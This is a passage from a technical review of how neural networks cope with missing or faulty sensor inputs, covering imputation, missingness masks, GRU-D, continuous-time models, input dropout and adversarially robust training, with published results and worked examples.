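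Adding the mask as extra inputs improved predictions even when values vanished at random and the mask therefore carried no information about the outcome. The researchers suggest that the output of the best function on filled data has to jump between a real reading and a fill of the same size, and that the mask lets the model make this jump. To test this, they shuffled the mask within each record, so that it still gave the number of missing values but no longer showed which ones they were. The shuffled mask left XGBoost unchanged but made the two neural networks worse, so the benefit came from knowing which inputs were missing.

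These are tables of separate records, not sequences, and every model was trained on filled data. Time-series tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that imputation accuracy matters more when the model is frozen. Kim and colleagues trained a forecaster on complete energy data, froze it, and fed it incomplete series that different imputers had filled. Its error twelve steps ahead was 0.254 with SAITS, a transformer-based imputer, 0.237 with CSDI, and 0.200 with their own method. Switching from SAITS to their method therefore cut the error by 21%, a substantial drop from changing only the imputer. But the test compared only learned imputers, so it doesn't show how much worse carrying the last value forward would have been.

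Sometimes a forecaster does better without any imputation. In *Revisiting Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Missing Values*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used traffic speeds from the San Francisco Bay Area with 40% of the values missing. The forecaster TimeXer predicted better from the incomplete series than from series filled in by another network, TimesNet. They argue that imputation is unreliable because there is no true value to learn from. This criticism is fair for imputers that train only on the final forecasting error, but it applies less to BRITS and CSDI, which learn from readings that did arrive. Those readings may still be a poor guide to the missing ones if the two differ systematically.

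Two classification results also fit the pattern of diminishing returns. In *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification*, a random forest scored 84.6% with median fills and 84.8% with the best imputer, while a simpler nearest-neighbour classifier gained one point, from 83.8% to 84.8%. In Cao and colleagues' tests on intensive-care records, a recurrent network called M-RNN filled gaps more accurately than GRU-D, which Che and colleagues designed for missing values, with an error of 0.451 against 0.559, but it was worse at predicting deaths. It ranked a patient who died above one who survived 80.0% of the time, against 82.8% for GRU-D. BRITS did best on both counts, but Cao and colleagues trained its imputer and classifier together, which someone with a frozen network can't do.

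Some models avoid explicit imputation. The one in *Investigating a Model-Agnostic and Imputation-Free Approach* (2025) forecast as well as or better than models given filled-in series. One of those models, iTransformer, did markedly worse when a nearest-neighbour method filled in the missing values, so a badly matched imputer can make forecasts much less accurate.

The best choice of model can also depend on the pattern of the gaps. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*, trained three classifiers, none of them recurrent, on complete series from 64 data sets. They then deleted values from the validation and test data, either at scattered points or in one block, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. Choosing a classifier on validation data with a different gap pattern from the test data lowered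 balanced accuracy by 1.14 percentage points on average, and by 2.46 points when 30% of the values were missing. The loss was negligible when 5% were missing. An agency that keeps its trained model therefore still has to test the model and the imputer together, on gaps like the ones it expects.

### One filled value or many

The main objection to imputation is that a single filled-in value doesn't include its uncertainty. The estimate of 12.4 vehicles for detector A has a standard deviation of 1.8, but the network receives it as if the detector had counted 12.4.

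Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, shows how filling gaps with predicted values distorts a data set. He deleted half the values of a variable at random and filled them by regression from two weakly related variables. The standard deviation fell from 1.04 to 0.82, and the correlation with one of the predictors rose from 0.48 to 0.60. Only 5.4% of values exceeded a threshold that 10% should exceed, so a network meant to detect extreme readings would receive about half as many as it should. Adding random noise of the right size to each fill repaired all three statistics, but it doubled the mean squared error of the fills, from 0.40 to 0.80. So the method that scores better on mean squared error, the usual measure, can produce less realistic data.

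A single noisy fill is a poor remedy for a live prediction, since the result then depends on the luck of the draw. Multiple imputation instead draws many plausible fills, runs the model on each and averages the predictions:

$$f_{\text{MI}}(x_{\text{obs}}) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\text{mis}} \mid X_{\text{obs}} = x_{\text{obs}}}\big[f(X_{\text{mis}}, x_{\text{obs}})\big]$$

Josse and colleagues proved that if the gaps are MAR and $f$ is the best predictor for complete data, this average is the best possible prediction from incomplete data. In their example with the squared input, the squares of five evenly spaced draws (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) average 0.33, almost exactly the right answer. The model needs no retraining, so this is the most useful theorem for anyone who wants to keep a network frozen. The spread of the predictions also shows how much the output depends on the missing reading.

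Drawing many possible fills for each gap takes more computing time and requires a good imputer. In a recurrent network, each draw has to be a complete path through the gap with its own hidden state, because averaging the fills first would bring back the original error. With 100 draws, the network runs 100 times. The draws must also come from the right distribution, which is hard to learn. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Imputation for Time-series Classification with Missing Data*, found that when an imputer and a classifier train together, the classifier can succeed even if the imputer produces arbitrary values such as zeros. To prevent this, they erased some observed values during training, which forced the classifier to rely on the fills.

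No number of draws helps if the absence of a reading is itself informative. Josse and colleagues give an example in which the input again lies between 0 and 1, and the outcome equals the input when the reading arrives and three times the input when it doesn't. A model trained only on complete records will predict 1/2 on average for the missing cases, however carefully they are filled in, but the correct average is 3/2. Something similar can happen in hospitals, where some measurements are impractical on critically ill patients. A network can learn that such a gap is a bad sign only if it can distinguish filled-in values from real readings.

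## The case for telling the network what is missing

A network can distinguish a filled-in value from a real reading if the pipeline also gives it the mask. In a hospital the mask is itself informative, because staff order many measurements only when they have a reason to. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) counted the days with laboratory results in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, who have severe and life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many such days as the healthy patients in class 1. The hour of a test is also informative. Staff usually draw blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round, and a test at another hour suggests that someone was worried. According to a review, *Using routinely collected clinical data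 for circadian medicine*, the time of day when a test is ordered sometimes predicts death better than its result does.

A lost packet of freeway sensor data reveals little about the traffic, but Le Morvan and Varoquaux found that a mask marking the missing values can help even when the gaps are random.

### Joining the mask to the readings

The simplest design joins three lists into one input vector: the readings, with the gaps filled somehow, the mask, and the time since each input last arrived. Che and colleagues write it as

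$$x_t \leftarrow [\,x_t;\ m_t;\ \delta_t\,]$$

For input $d$, the elapsed time starts at 0 and then follows

$$\delta^d_t = s_t - s_{t-1} + (1 - m^d_{t-1})\,\delta^d_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is the clock time of step $t$. The count restarts after each reading and otherwise keeps growing. Take detectors A, B, C and E at step 5 of the freeway example. B last reported at step 3, with 9 vehicles. If the pipeline holds that value, the readings are 13, 9, 4 and 10, the mask is 1, 0, 1, 1, and the elapsed times are 1, 2, 1 and 1. The network receives twelve numbers instead of four.

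In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) tested missing-value indicators without the elapsed times. Their indicator is 1 when a value is missing, the reverse of the mask used here. They trained an LSTM to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had, using data from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit in Los Angeles, with 13 measurements in hourly steps. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the model scores a diagnosis that applies above one that doesn't, with all patients and diagnoses pooled. As a baseline, ranking the diagnoses by how common they are scores 0.713.

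| What the LSTM received | Gaps filled with zero | Gaps filled with the last value |
|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 0.866 | 0.860 |
| Readings and indicators | 0.873 | 0.869 |

The indicators helped a little in both cases. An LSTM that received only the indicators still scored 0.841. For end-stage kidney disease, the indicators alone scored higher than the measurements alone (0.904 against 0.855), although only about 25 children in the test set would have had that diagnosis. For scoliosis, adding the indicators to the measurements lowered the score from 0.914 to 0.897.

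Zeros may have worked better than held values because an exact zero is easy to recognise as a gap. If so, the LSTM was already inferring part of the mask. Lipton and colleagues doubt that anyone can completely hide missingness from a sufficiently powerful model.

They also show why a linear model gains less. Such a model adds up terms of the form $wx + \theta m$, where $m$ is their indicator. When the input is missing, $x$ is 0 and $m$ is 1, so the term equals $\theta$. Filling the gap with the constant $\theta / w$ would have given the same result, so the model can learn only one fixed substitute for each input. A recurrent network can combine the indicator with the rest of the record, so it can respond differently when a heart rate is missing because the patient has gone for a walk and when it is missing because of an emergency.

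### How GRU-D works

A network that receives the joined vector has to learn from the data what a long gap means. Che and colleagues built two assumptions about gaps into their network, GRU-D. The first is that the body tends to return to its normal levels, so as a reading ages, the average becomes a better guess than the reading. The second is that an input should have less influence the longer it has been missing.

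Both assumptions enter through a decay factor between 0 and 1:

$$\gamma_t = \exp\{-\max(0,\ W_\gamma \delta_t + b_\gamma)\}$$

GRU-D uses one set of these factors, $\gamma_x$, to fill the gaps. If $x'$ is the input's last reading and $\bar{x}$ its average in training, the network receives

$$\hat{x}_t = m_t x_t + (1 - m_t)\big[\gamma_{x,t}\, x' + (1 - \gamma_{x,t})\, \bar{x}\big]$$

Suppose a patient's last recorded heart rate was 120, the average is 90, and training has set this input's weight $w$ to 0.2 and its constant $b$ to 0.

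| Steps since the last reading | Decay factor | Filled-in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.819 | 114.6 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 101.0 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 94.1 |

Two familiar methods are extreme cases of this decay. With $w$ and $b$ at 0, GRU-D holds the last value forever, and with a very large $w$ it fills in the average at once. A negative $b$ delays the decay, so at $b = -1$ the value would stay at 120 for five steps before starting to fall. When Che and colleagues trained GRU-D to predict deaths in intensive care, the decay factor was almost constant for most inputs, but it fell steeply for a few, including temperature, respiration rate and the acidity of arterial blood.

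A second set of factors, $\gamma_h$, shrinks the hidden state before each update, and the mask goes into both gates and the candidate through new weights $V$:

$$\hat{h}_{t-1} = \gamma_{h,t} \odot h_{t-1}$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z \hat{x}_t + U_z \hat{h}_{t-1} + V_z m_t + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r \hat{x}_t + U_r \hat{h}_{t-1} + V_r m_t + b_r)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W \hat{x}_t + U(r_t \odot \hat{h}_{t-1}) + V m_t + b)$$
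$$h_t = \hat{h}_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - \hat{h}_{t-1})$$

Each input's fill depends only on its own elapsed time, but each hidden unit's decay can depend on the elapsed times of all the inputs. Because the old state shrinks during a gap, the first reading afterwards counts for relatively more. The Kalman filter has a similar effect, except that it keeps its estimate during the gap and GRU-D pulls its state towards zero. (LSTM designs such as Time-LSTM let elapsed time act on the gates instead.)

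The slide towards the average suits a heart rate better than it suits traffic at rush hour.

### The original experiments

Che and colleagues tested GRU-D in 2016 on two sets of intensive-care records, using the first 48 hours to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. MIMIC-III supplied 19,714 admissions with 99 inputs and 1,716 deaths, and the PhysioNet challenge of 2012 supplied 4,000 records with 33 inputs and 554 deaths. On average 96% of the values were missing in the first set and 82% in the second. All the recurrent networks had about the same number of weights. These are their AUC scores:

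| Model | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, last value held | 0.829 | 0.818 |
| Random forest with the mask | 0.829 | 0.816 |
| GRU, gaps filled with the average | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| GRU, last value held | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| GRU with the joined vector | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

The joined vector improved on filling alone for MIMIC-III but not for PhysioNet. Che and colleagues also tested its parts separately. With the mask alone, the GRU scored 0.837 on MIMIC-III and 0.823 on PhysioNet, and with the elapsed times alone it scored 0.827 and 0.813, so elapsed time was of little use as a plain input. It helped more when used to control decay. Decaying only the inputs gave 0.835 and 0.833, decaying only the hidden state gave 0.843 and 0.824, and GRU-D, which decays both, did best. Most of the PhysioNet scores varied by about 0.01 between test folds, so the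 smaller differences there mean little.

On MIMIC-III, GRU-D scored as well with 36 hours of data as the random forest did with 48. Che and colleagues call this twelve-hour advantage highly significant for intensive care, but they didn't test whether doctors could have used it.

In another experiment, Che and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the gaps being informative. They took 378 complete recordings of gestures, in five classes, and made four versions with the same share of values missing, varying how closely the missing rates followed the class. GRUs that only filled the gaps did about equally well on all four. The joined vector and GRU-D both improved as the link between missing rates and class grew stronger. When the link was weak, the joined vector failed, while GRU-D still did best. The joined vector may have failed because it triples the number of inputs, and with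 so few recordings the network can easily fit chance patterns in the mask.

### Letting the hidden state change between readings

GRU-D's hidden state can only shrink during a gap. Continuous-time networks allow it to do more, by describing its movement with a differential equation:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = f_\theta(h(t))$$

If $f_\theta(h)$ is $-wh$, the state after a gap of length $d$ is $e^{-wd}$ times the old one, which is the kind of decay GRU-D uses. If $f_\theta$ is a small neural network, the state can also rise, oscillate or settle at some level. A numerical solver computes the state's path in many small steps.

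The main designs differ in how they incorporate the readings. An ODE-RNN evolves the state until the next reading and then applies an ordinary recurrent update. A latent ODE condenses the record into a starting state and computes the whole path from there. GRU-ODE-Bayes, as *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026) describes it, adds a Bayesian update at each observation. A neural controlled differential equation fits a curve through the readings and uses it to update the state continuously. In live use, the method for drawing the curve must not depend on the next reading.

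*PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* describes such methods as well suited to problems that require modelling observation times directly, though its own model keeps an hourly grid because its clinical outcomes require one. They are less useful for a detector that reports every 30 seconds and sometimes misses a reading.

*Still Competitive* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2025) compared several of these designs with GRU-D at forecasting the next readings. One dataset came from American weather stations, with half its time points removed at random, and the other three were clinical. The table shows mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a column. ContiFormer combines a differential equation with attention, the mechanism transformers use to relate points in a sequence. mTAND uses attention without a differential equation.

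| Model | Weather | PhysioNet | MIMIC-III, 96 inputs | MIMIC-III, 506 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE-RNN | 0.019 | 0.770 | 6.40 | 1.43 |
| Latent ODE | 0.007 | 0.676 | 6.66 | 1.21 |
| ContiFormer | 0.005 | 0.479 | 7.12 | 1.35 |
| mTAND | 0.007 | 0.330 | 5.96 | 1.26 |
| GRU-D | 0.015 | 0.672 | 6.62 | 0.98 |
| GRUwE | 0.015 | 0.261 | 4.65 | 0.82 |

On the weather data, latent ODE and ContiFormer had at most half of GRU-D's error. The differential equation alone can't explain this advantage, because mTAND did as well as latent ODE without one, and ODE-RNN, which has one, did no better than GRU-D. On the largest clinical set, GRU-D beat all three models that solve differential equations, and those three were also the slowest to train.

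The last row shows GRUwE, Joshi and Hauskrecht's own simplified relative of GRU-D. It keeps the mask and the decay of the hidden state, but fills every gap with zero and tracks only the time since the previous observation of any kind. They argue that GRU-D's fills can carry estimation errors forward. GRUwE's much lower errors on the clinical sets support this argument, although the two models differ in several ways. However, they attribute GRU-D's second place on the largest set to the way its fills move towards the average, which probably fits those data.

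### Where GRU-D stands in 2026

Ten years on, researchers still use GRU-D as a baseline. *INTERVenE* (2026) calls it "the canonical recurrent approach to irregular clinical sampling". How well GRU-D performs depends heavily on the task.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026), which used 207,515 intensive-care stays from two databases. The researchers gave GRU-D and a set of transformers the first 24 hours of 84 inputs, with masks, and trained XGBoost on summaries of each input. They scored the models by average precision, which reflects the share of a model's alarms that are correct across all alarm thresholds. In predicting death within the following 24 hours, GRU-D scored highest on both databases and on the two combined. On the newer MIMIC-IV records it scored 0.480, against 0.456 for the best transformer, which was pretrained on unlabelled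 records, and 0.402 for XGBoost. These transformers average their output over all the hours, which may blur a sudden decline, but Ill and colleagues did not test this explanation.

For acute kidney injury on MIMIC-IV, XGBoost clearly outperformed GRU-D, scoring 0.729 against 0.661. The definition of the injury may have helped XGBoost, because it compares later creatinine levels with the lowest of the first day, and XGBoost receives each input's lowest value directly. The summaries given to XGBoost also include how often staff measured each input, which provides much of the information in the mask.

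GRU-D looks much weaker on P19, a benchmark of 38,803 hospital records for predicting sepsis. *Measurement-Triggered Channel Memories for Irregularly Sampled Clinical and Wearable Time Series* (Keski-Valkama, 2026) lists its average precision as 46.9%, compared with 61.8% for boosted trees on simple summaries and 63.9% for the paper's own model. Keski-Valkama took the GRU-D figure from an earlier paper's compilation rather than rerunning the model. Differences in set-up can change scores considerably, as with Raindrop, another older network, which scores 51.8% in one published setting and 61.2% in another. Still, set-up alone probably doesn't explain all of the 15-point gap between GRU-D and boosted trees.

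Keski-Valkama's model is itself a continuous-time recurrent network, and it needs little computation. Its hidden state consists of components that decay and rotate at learned rates, so the model can update it across a gap of any length with a single multiplication, without a solver. Each input also has its own store for its count, average, extremes and last reading. When Keski-Valkama removed the hidden state and the decaying part of each store, average precision fell by 6.7 points, so the order and timing of readings added information that the summaries lacked.

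### Wearable models trained on incomplete records

A smartwatch loses data when its owner charges it or wears it loosely, or when it switches off a sensor to save power. *LSM-2* (Xu, Narayanswamy and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, used 1.6 million day-long records, about 40 million hours in total, of 26 signals from five sensors. Every record had gaps, and on average 49% of the values were missing. An earlier version of the model filled the gaps before training, but LSM-2 leaves them unfilled.

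LSM-2 is a transformer, not a recurrent network. It cuts each signal into ten-minute patches, 3,744 a day in total, and combines two masks. The inherited mask marks patches that were missing from the original data. The artificial mask hides more patches, either at random, across all signals at certain times, or across the whole day for certain signals. The encoder, which produces the summary of the day, ignores every masked patch. A decoder then reconstructs the masked patches, and training penalises errors only on the artificially hidden ones, because only those have known values.

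GRU-D can learn from the mask that a missing test is a bad sign, whereas LSM-2 uses the mask mainly to keep made-up values out of its summary.

The change brought little improvement when the models used all the sensors available in each record. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, LSM-2 reached 0.651 for hypertension and its predecessor 0.640. For recognising 20 activities, LSM-2 scored 0.474 and its predecessor 0.470, while a conventional network trained for that task reached 0.729. The benefit appeared when Xu and colleagues removed whole sensors or parts of the day, where LSM-2 held up better in 11 of 12 tests. Without the optical pulse sensor, its hypertension score fell from 0.65 to 0.61, and its predecessor's fell from 0.64 to 0.57. Without the accelerometer, both models recognised activities poorly, with LSM-2 scoring 0.20 and its predecessor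 0.14.

LSM-2 differs from its predecessor in using both an inherited mask, which marks the real gaps in the data, and a wider variety of artificial masks. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of each. Training without the inherited mask lowered the activity score from 0.474 to 0.445 and the anxiety score from 0.683 to 0.671. Training with only random artificial masks lowered the original scores to 0.460 and 0.637, respectively. For anxiety, the variety of artificial masks therefore mattered more than marking the real gaps.

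*VCR* (2026) objects that when a whole sensor is missing, LSM-2 has to learn to reconstruct that sensor's raw signal, including details that no other sensor could predict. Google has still kept the approach. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a successor, SensorFM, on data from five million people. A simple linear model using its summaries beat models built on hand-designed features in 34 of 35 health tasks. When they deleted an hour from a day's record, SensorFM's estimate of the daily step count was still 99.7% accurate. But all the data came from Fitbit and Pixel watches, and Narayanswamy and colleagues warn that the model would probably need additional adaptation for other devices.

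### Where a mask is no help

A network that draws conclusions from gaps in its input relies on those gaps keeping their meaning. Pike (2026) found in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* that observation patterns improved predictions within one institution but had no clear benefit after transfer to other hospitals.

All these designs also need a fixed list of inputs, so the mask has no entry for the unannounced detector D. GRU-D would also need a decay rate for D and D's average value in the training data, and neither exists for a detector that has just appeared.

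The elapsed time for detector B, which the roadworks destroyed, keeps growing and soon exceeds anything in the training data. The fill settles at B's average, but B's elapsed time can also enter the decay of every hidden unit. If a unit gives it a weight of 0.02 and nothing offsets this, the decay factor after 200 steps is $e^{-4}$, or 0.018. The unit then loses 98% of its memory at every step, including what came from detectors that still work. Engineers can prevent this by capping the elapsed time at the longest gap in the training data.

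The mask can also be wrong. The P19 files store missing values as zeros, so Keski-Valkama had to count every zero as missing, including any that were real readings. The stuck detector E causes the opposite error, in which false readings are marked as present. It still sends a number at every step, so its mask stays at 1 and its elapsed time never exceeds one step. GRU-D treats each false 10 as a fresh reading, with no decay towards the average, until a separate check detects the fault and sets E's mask to 0.

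## The case for training with inputs removed

A correct mask is of limited use to a network, such as Gupta's fusion LSTM, that was never trained without the missing input. Supporters of input dropout change the training instead, because they expect that a network trained with each input sometimes removed won't depend on any one of them.

Input dropout deletes sensor readings, whereas ordinary dropout deletes hidden units, the intermediate values inside a network, to stop the network from fitting chance patterns. With ordinary dropout, every sensor's reading still reaches the network in every example, so the network can still rely mostly on one sensor.

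### What deletion does to the weights

Take a linear model that estimates $y$ from two detector counts after z-score normalisation. Training keeps each count with probability $q$ and otherwise sets it to zero. It also divides the counts it keeps by $q$, as dropout software usually does, so that their average contribution stays the same. The expected squared error on one example is then

$$(y - w_1 x_1 - w_2 x_2)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\left(w_1^2 x_1^2 + w_2^2 x_2^2\right)$$

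The left-hand part is the ordinary error. The rest acts as a penalty on large weights.

Suppose $q$ is 0.5 and both detectors always give the same count, which equals $y$. Without deletion, any two weights that add up to 1 give no error, including 1 and 0. With deletion, the average error is $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Weights of 1 and 0 give an error of 1, weights of ½ and ½ give ½, and the minimum is ⅓, with both weights at ⅓. Because training with deletion spreads the weight evenly, the estimate halves if either detector fails, whereas with weights of 1 and 0 it falls to zero if the first detector fails.

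If the detectors are instead on unrelated roads and $y$ is the sum of their counts, neither can replace the other. The average error becomes $(1 - w_1)^2 + (1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is smallest when both weights are ½, although the correct weights are 1. Deletion shrinks the weight on an isolated input because no other input can take on that weight. Recurrent networks aren't linear, so this is only a guide to how input dropout affects them.

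### Choosing what to delete

The simplest procedure deletes each input at each step with a fixed probability. This mostly trains a recurrent network on short gaps. Even at a deletion rate of 50%, the chance that detector A is missing for 20 steps in a row is about one in a million. The network learns to handle lost packets using a hidden state that still holds A's recent readings, but it hardly ever has to work without A for long.

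Mena, Arenas and Dengel (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation*, delete a whole sensor for a whole window. A sensor here is a group of inputs, such as the eleven optical measurements from one satellite. For every batch of training examples, their method, ISensD, makes a random draw for each sensor to determine whether to set all its inputs to zero at every step. The network then predicts from the remaining sensors, and training corrects its weights as usual. A variant needs no deletion rate because it picks at random from all possible combinations of sensors.

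The researchers tested ISensD on identifying crops, estimating vegetation moisture and estimating air pollution in five Chinese cities. When they hid sensors at test time, performance always fell less than it did for the same network without ISensD. Their main network was convolutional, but a GRU version showed the same general pattern.

When one fault can disable several inputs, training also needs to remove those inputs together. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a force sensor for surgical robots with eight channels on four optical fibres, so one fracture disables two channels. Training deletes random channels to imitate faulty connectors, and whole pairs to imitate broken fibres. If it deleted only one channel at a time, the network could learn to rely on the other channel of the same fibre, which would also be lost in a fracture.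 The network receives training averages in place of the missing channels, along with the mask.

Some systems train with whole modalities removed. In Zhou, Jia and colleagues' *Sense Less, Infer More* (2026), a small controller selects which of a wearable device's sensors to switch on in the next time window, and training penalises it for each one it uses. The main network, a transformer, therefore trains with the others missing. The researchers then turned the controller off and removed modalities at random. Accuracy at recognising 12 activities was 99.12% with every modality present, 99.08% when each had a 50% chance of removal, and 87.21% when the chance was 80%.

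### Practising on realistic faults

Deleting inputs prepares a network for missing data, but a faulty sensor often keeps sending wrong readings. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025), in *From Faults to Features*, trained a transformer to correct such readings before it learned its main task. The procedure doesn't depend on the type of network, though they did not test a recurrent one.

The data came from expert drivers racing a 1963 Corvette on two tracks. Each example was one second long, with 11 channels and 20 steps. Training had two stages:

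1. Damage about a tenth of each example, usually by corrupting one channel from start to finish. A third of each batch gets the channel's average, a third gets a constant offset of up to three standard deviations, and a third gets random noise.
2. Train the network to reconstruct the original values, and count errors only at the damaged positions.
3. Freeze the part of the network that summarises the input, and replace the part that does the reconstruction with a new output layer stack.
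4. Train only the new layers on the real task, which here was to estimate how fast the car was sliding sideways.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the first stage. The network receives no mask, so it has to learn which channel is wrong from the others. The method is therefore one of the few that could help with detector E, which fails silently.

Brandt and colleagues compared this network with one that had no pretraining and with one pretrained only with channels replaced by their averages, which is close to ordinary input dropout. The averages-only network did best when a channel was replaced by its average, but it did worse than the network with no pretraining when a channel had a constant offset on the unfamiliar track. Pretraining on all three faults gave the best protection against offsets and also helped when the researchers doubled a channel's values, a fault that had not appeared in training.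 The comparison with the averages-only network is more informative because both networks had 600 rounds of pretraining, while the network without pretraining had only 50 rounds of training in total.

The researchers then used the method in a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a skidpad, a paved area for testing cars at the limit of their grip. The network estimated the sideslip angle, which is the angle between where the car points and where it is going:

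$$\beta = \arctan\left(\frac{v_y}{v_x}\right)$$

Here $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the forward and sideways speeds. The controller steered using this estimate while the researchers corrupted one wheel-speed sensor at a time.

On the first attempt with the network that had no pretraining, the safety driver had to intervene after a few seconds. On the second, an offset in the wheel speed produced large errors in the estimated angle, and the car crossed the virtual edge of the track. Replacing the wheel speed with its average had little effect on that network. The pretrained network kept the car stable under all three faults, but it too let the car become unstable when the researchers corrupted the forward-speed sensor. Brandt and colleagues suggest giving the most critical channels more weight in training. These drives show that the method can work in a real car, but there were too few to show much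 about how often it would fail.

Results from robot controllers with cameras also suggest that training on one fault helps only partly with others. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) trained the robot-control model π0.5 with a black frame in place of a camera image in 20% of training samples, then tested it with a camera frozen on an old image. The training raised the success rate from 2.7% to 53.0% when the frozen camera was the one that views the whole scene, and from 0% to 30.0% when it was the one on the robot's wrist.

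### Early results from control

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) simulated sensor failures that came in bursts. The controller, a non-recurrent network, chose which traffic got a green light at a simulated four-way junction. For each phase of the lights, it received the length of the longest queue among the lanes in that phase. At every step, a working sensor had a 1% chance of failing and a failed one had a 5% chance of recovering, so each sensor was out about a sixth of the time, in bursts that averaged 20 steps. A failed sensor reported an empty queue.

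The table gives average travel times in seconds. Without sensor failures, the controller achieved 202, compared with 341 for fixed timings and 300 for a conventional system that responds to traffic. The other lanes of a phase can partly compensate for a failed sensor in the "single lanes" rows, but not in the "whole phase" rows.

| Failures | What fails | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
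| Bursts of about 20 steps | Single lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Bursts of about 20 steps | Whole phase | 355 | 286 |
| Bursts of about 200 steps | Single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| Bursts of about 200 steps | Whole phase | 437 | 281 |
| One failure of two hours | Single lane | 223 | 215 |
| One failure of two hours | Whole phase | 241 | 234 |

The dropout in this table is the ordinary kind, which deletes hidden units. All these controllers trained with sensor failures present, so the failures acted as input dropout. That alone was not enough, since two of the controllers trained without hidden-unit dropout did worse than fixed timings. Rodrigues and Azevedo think that dropping hidden units made the network learn several ways of reading the traffic from different combinations of inputs. If so, the two kinds of dropout complement each other.

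The timing of sensor deletion during training also matters. Bohez, Verbelen and colleagues (2017), in *Sensor Fusion for Robot Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot to find and pick up a drinks can. The robot had one laser scanner on its body and received readings over Wi-Fi from two more in the corners of the arena. When the researchers deleted the remote scanners at random from the start of training, the robot did not learn well.

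They then trained the network with all three scanners until it stopped improving, and only afterwards began deleting each remote scanner with a probability of 50%. In this second stage, the network no longer learned from rewards. It learned to match the outputs that the finished network had produced with every scanner available:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a;\theta^{*}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\big]$$

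$Q$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $\theta^{*}$ is the weights of the finished network, and $\theta$ is the weights still being trained. The order probably mattered because the first stage uses the network's own estimates as part of its training target, and deleting sensors at that stage made the target too unreliable to learn from.

Before the second stage, the robot performed worse than random movements when both remote scanners were removed. Afterwards, it did as well without them as a robot trained only with its own scanner, and with all three scanners it did almost as well as it had before the second stage. These networks had no memory, and Bohez and colleagues left recurrent networks to later work. Skand, Pandit and colleagues have since proposed masked training for robots as an alternative to reconstructing lost readings or retraining the controller after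 a failure (*Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust*, 2025).

### When an adversary chooses the deletions

Training with random deletion prepares a model better for accidental losses than for attacks. Spammers can leave out the words that a filter relies on, and someone who can jam one sensor's radio link will pick the most useful sensor. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, therefore trained a classifier to withstand the most harmful deletion.

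Their classifier is linear. It computes the score $w \cdot x$ and assigns the class $y$, either +1 or −1, by the score's sign. The adversary may set $K$ inputs to zero in each example, and can choose different ones each time. Training looks for the weights that do best against this adversary:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max_{\alpha_i} \big[\,1 - y_i\, w \cdot (x_i \odot (1 - \alpha_i))\,\big]_+$$

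Each $\alpha_i$ is a list of ones and zeros with exactly $K$ ones, which mark the deleted inputs. The brackets $[\cdot]_+$ turn negative numbers into zero, so an example has zero loss if its score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. $C$ sets how strongly errors are penalized relative to large weights.

For a linear classifier, the adversary's best move is easy to find. Input $j$ contributes $y_i w_j x_{ij}$ to the correct answer, and the adversary deletes the $K$ largest contributions. If three inputs contribute 2.0, 0.3 and 0.2, the total of 2.5 is comfortable, but deleting the largest leaves 0.5 and a loss of 0.5. Globerson and Roweis showed that the sum of the $K$ largest contributions is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

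$$\min_{z_i,\, v_i}\ K z_i + \sum_j v_{ij} \quad \text{with}\quad z_i + v_{ij} \ge y_i w_j x_{ij},\quad v_{ij} \ge 0$$

Replacing the inner maximum with this turns the problem into a single quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The number of variables grows with the number of examples times the number of inputs, so the method is practical for up to about a thousand of each.

Random dropout gives no such protection, because it minimises the average loss over deletions. Suppose there are ten inputs and exactly one will be deleted. One classifier has a loss of 0.9 if input 1 is deleted and no loss otherwise, and another has a loss of 0.1 whichever input is deleted. Their average losses are 0.09 and 0.10, so training with random deletion favours the first classifier, even though an adversary can raise its loss to 0.9 by deleting input 1.

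The evidence for the method is narrower than the theory. In an artificial test with 20 inputs, Globerson and Roweis deleted the most informative input more and more often. A standard classifier's error rose, while the robust classifier's error stayed roughly constant. The robust classifier also usually did better on handwritten digits and spam, but in those tests they deleted pixels and words at random. They also chose $K$ using examples with the same amount of deletion as the test data, which a defender would not normally have.

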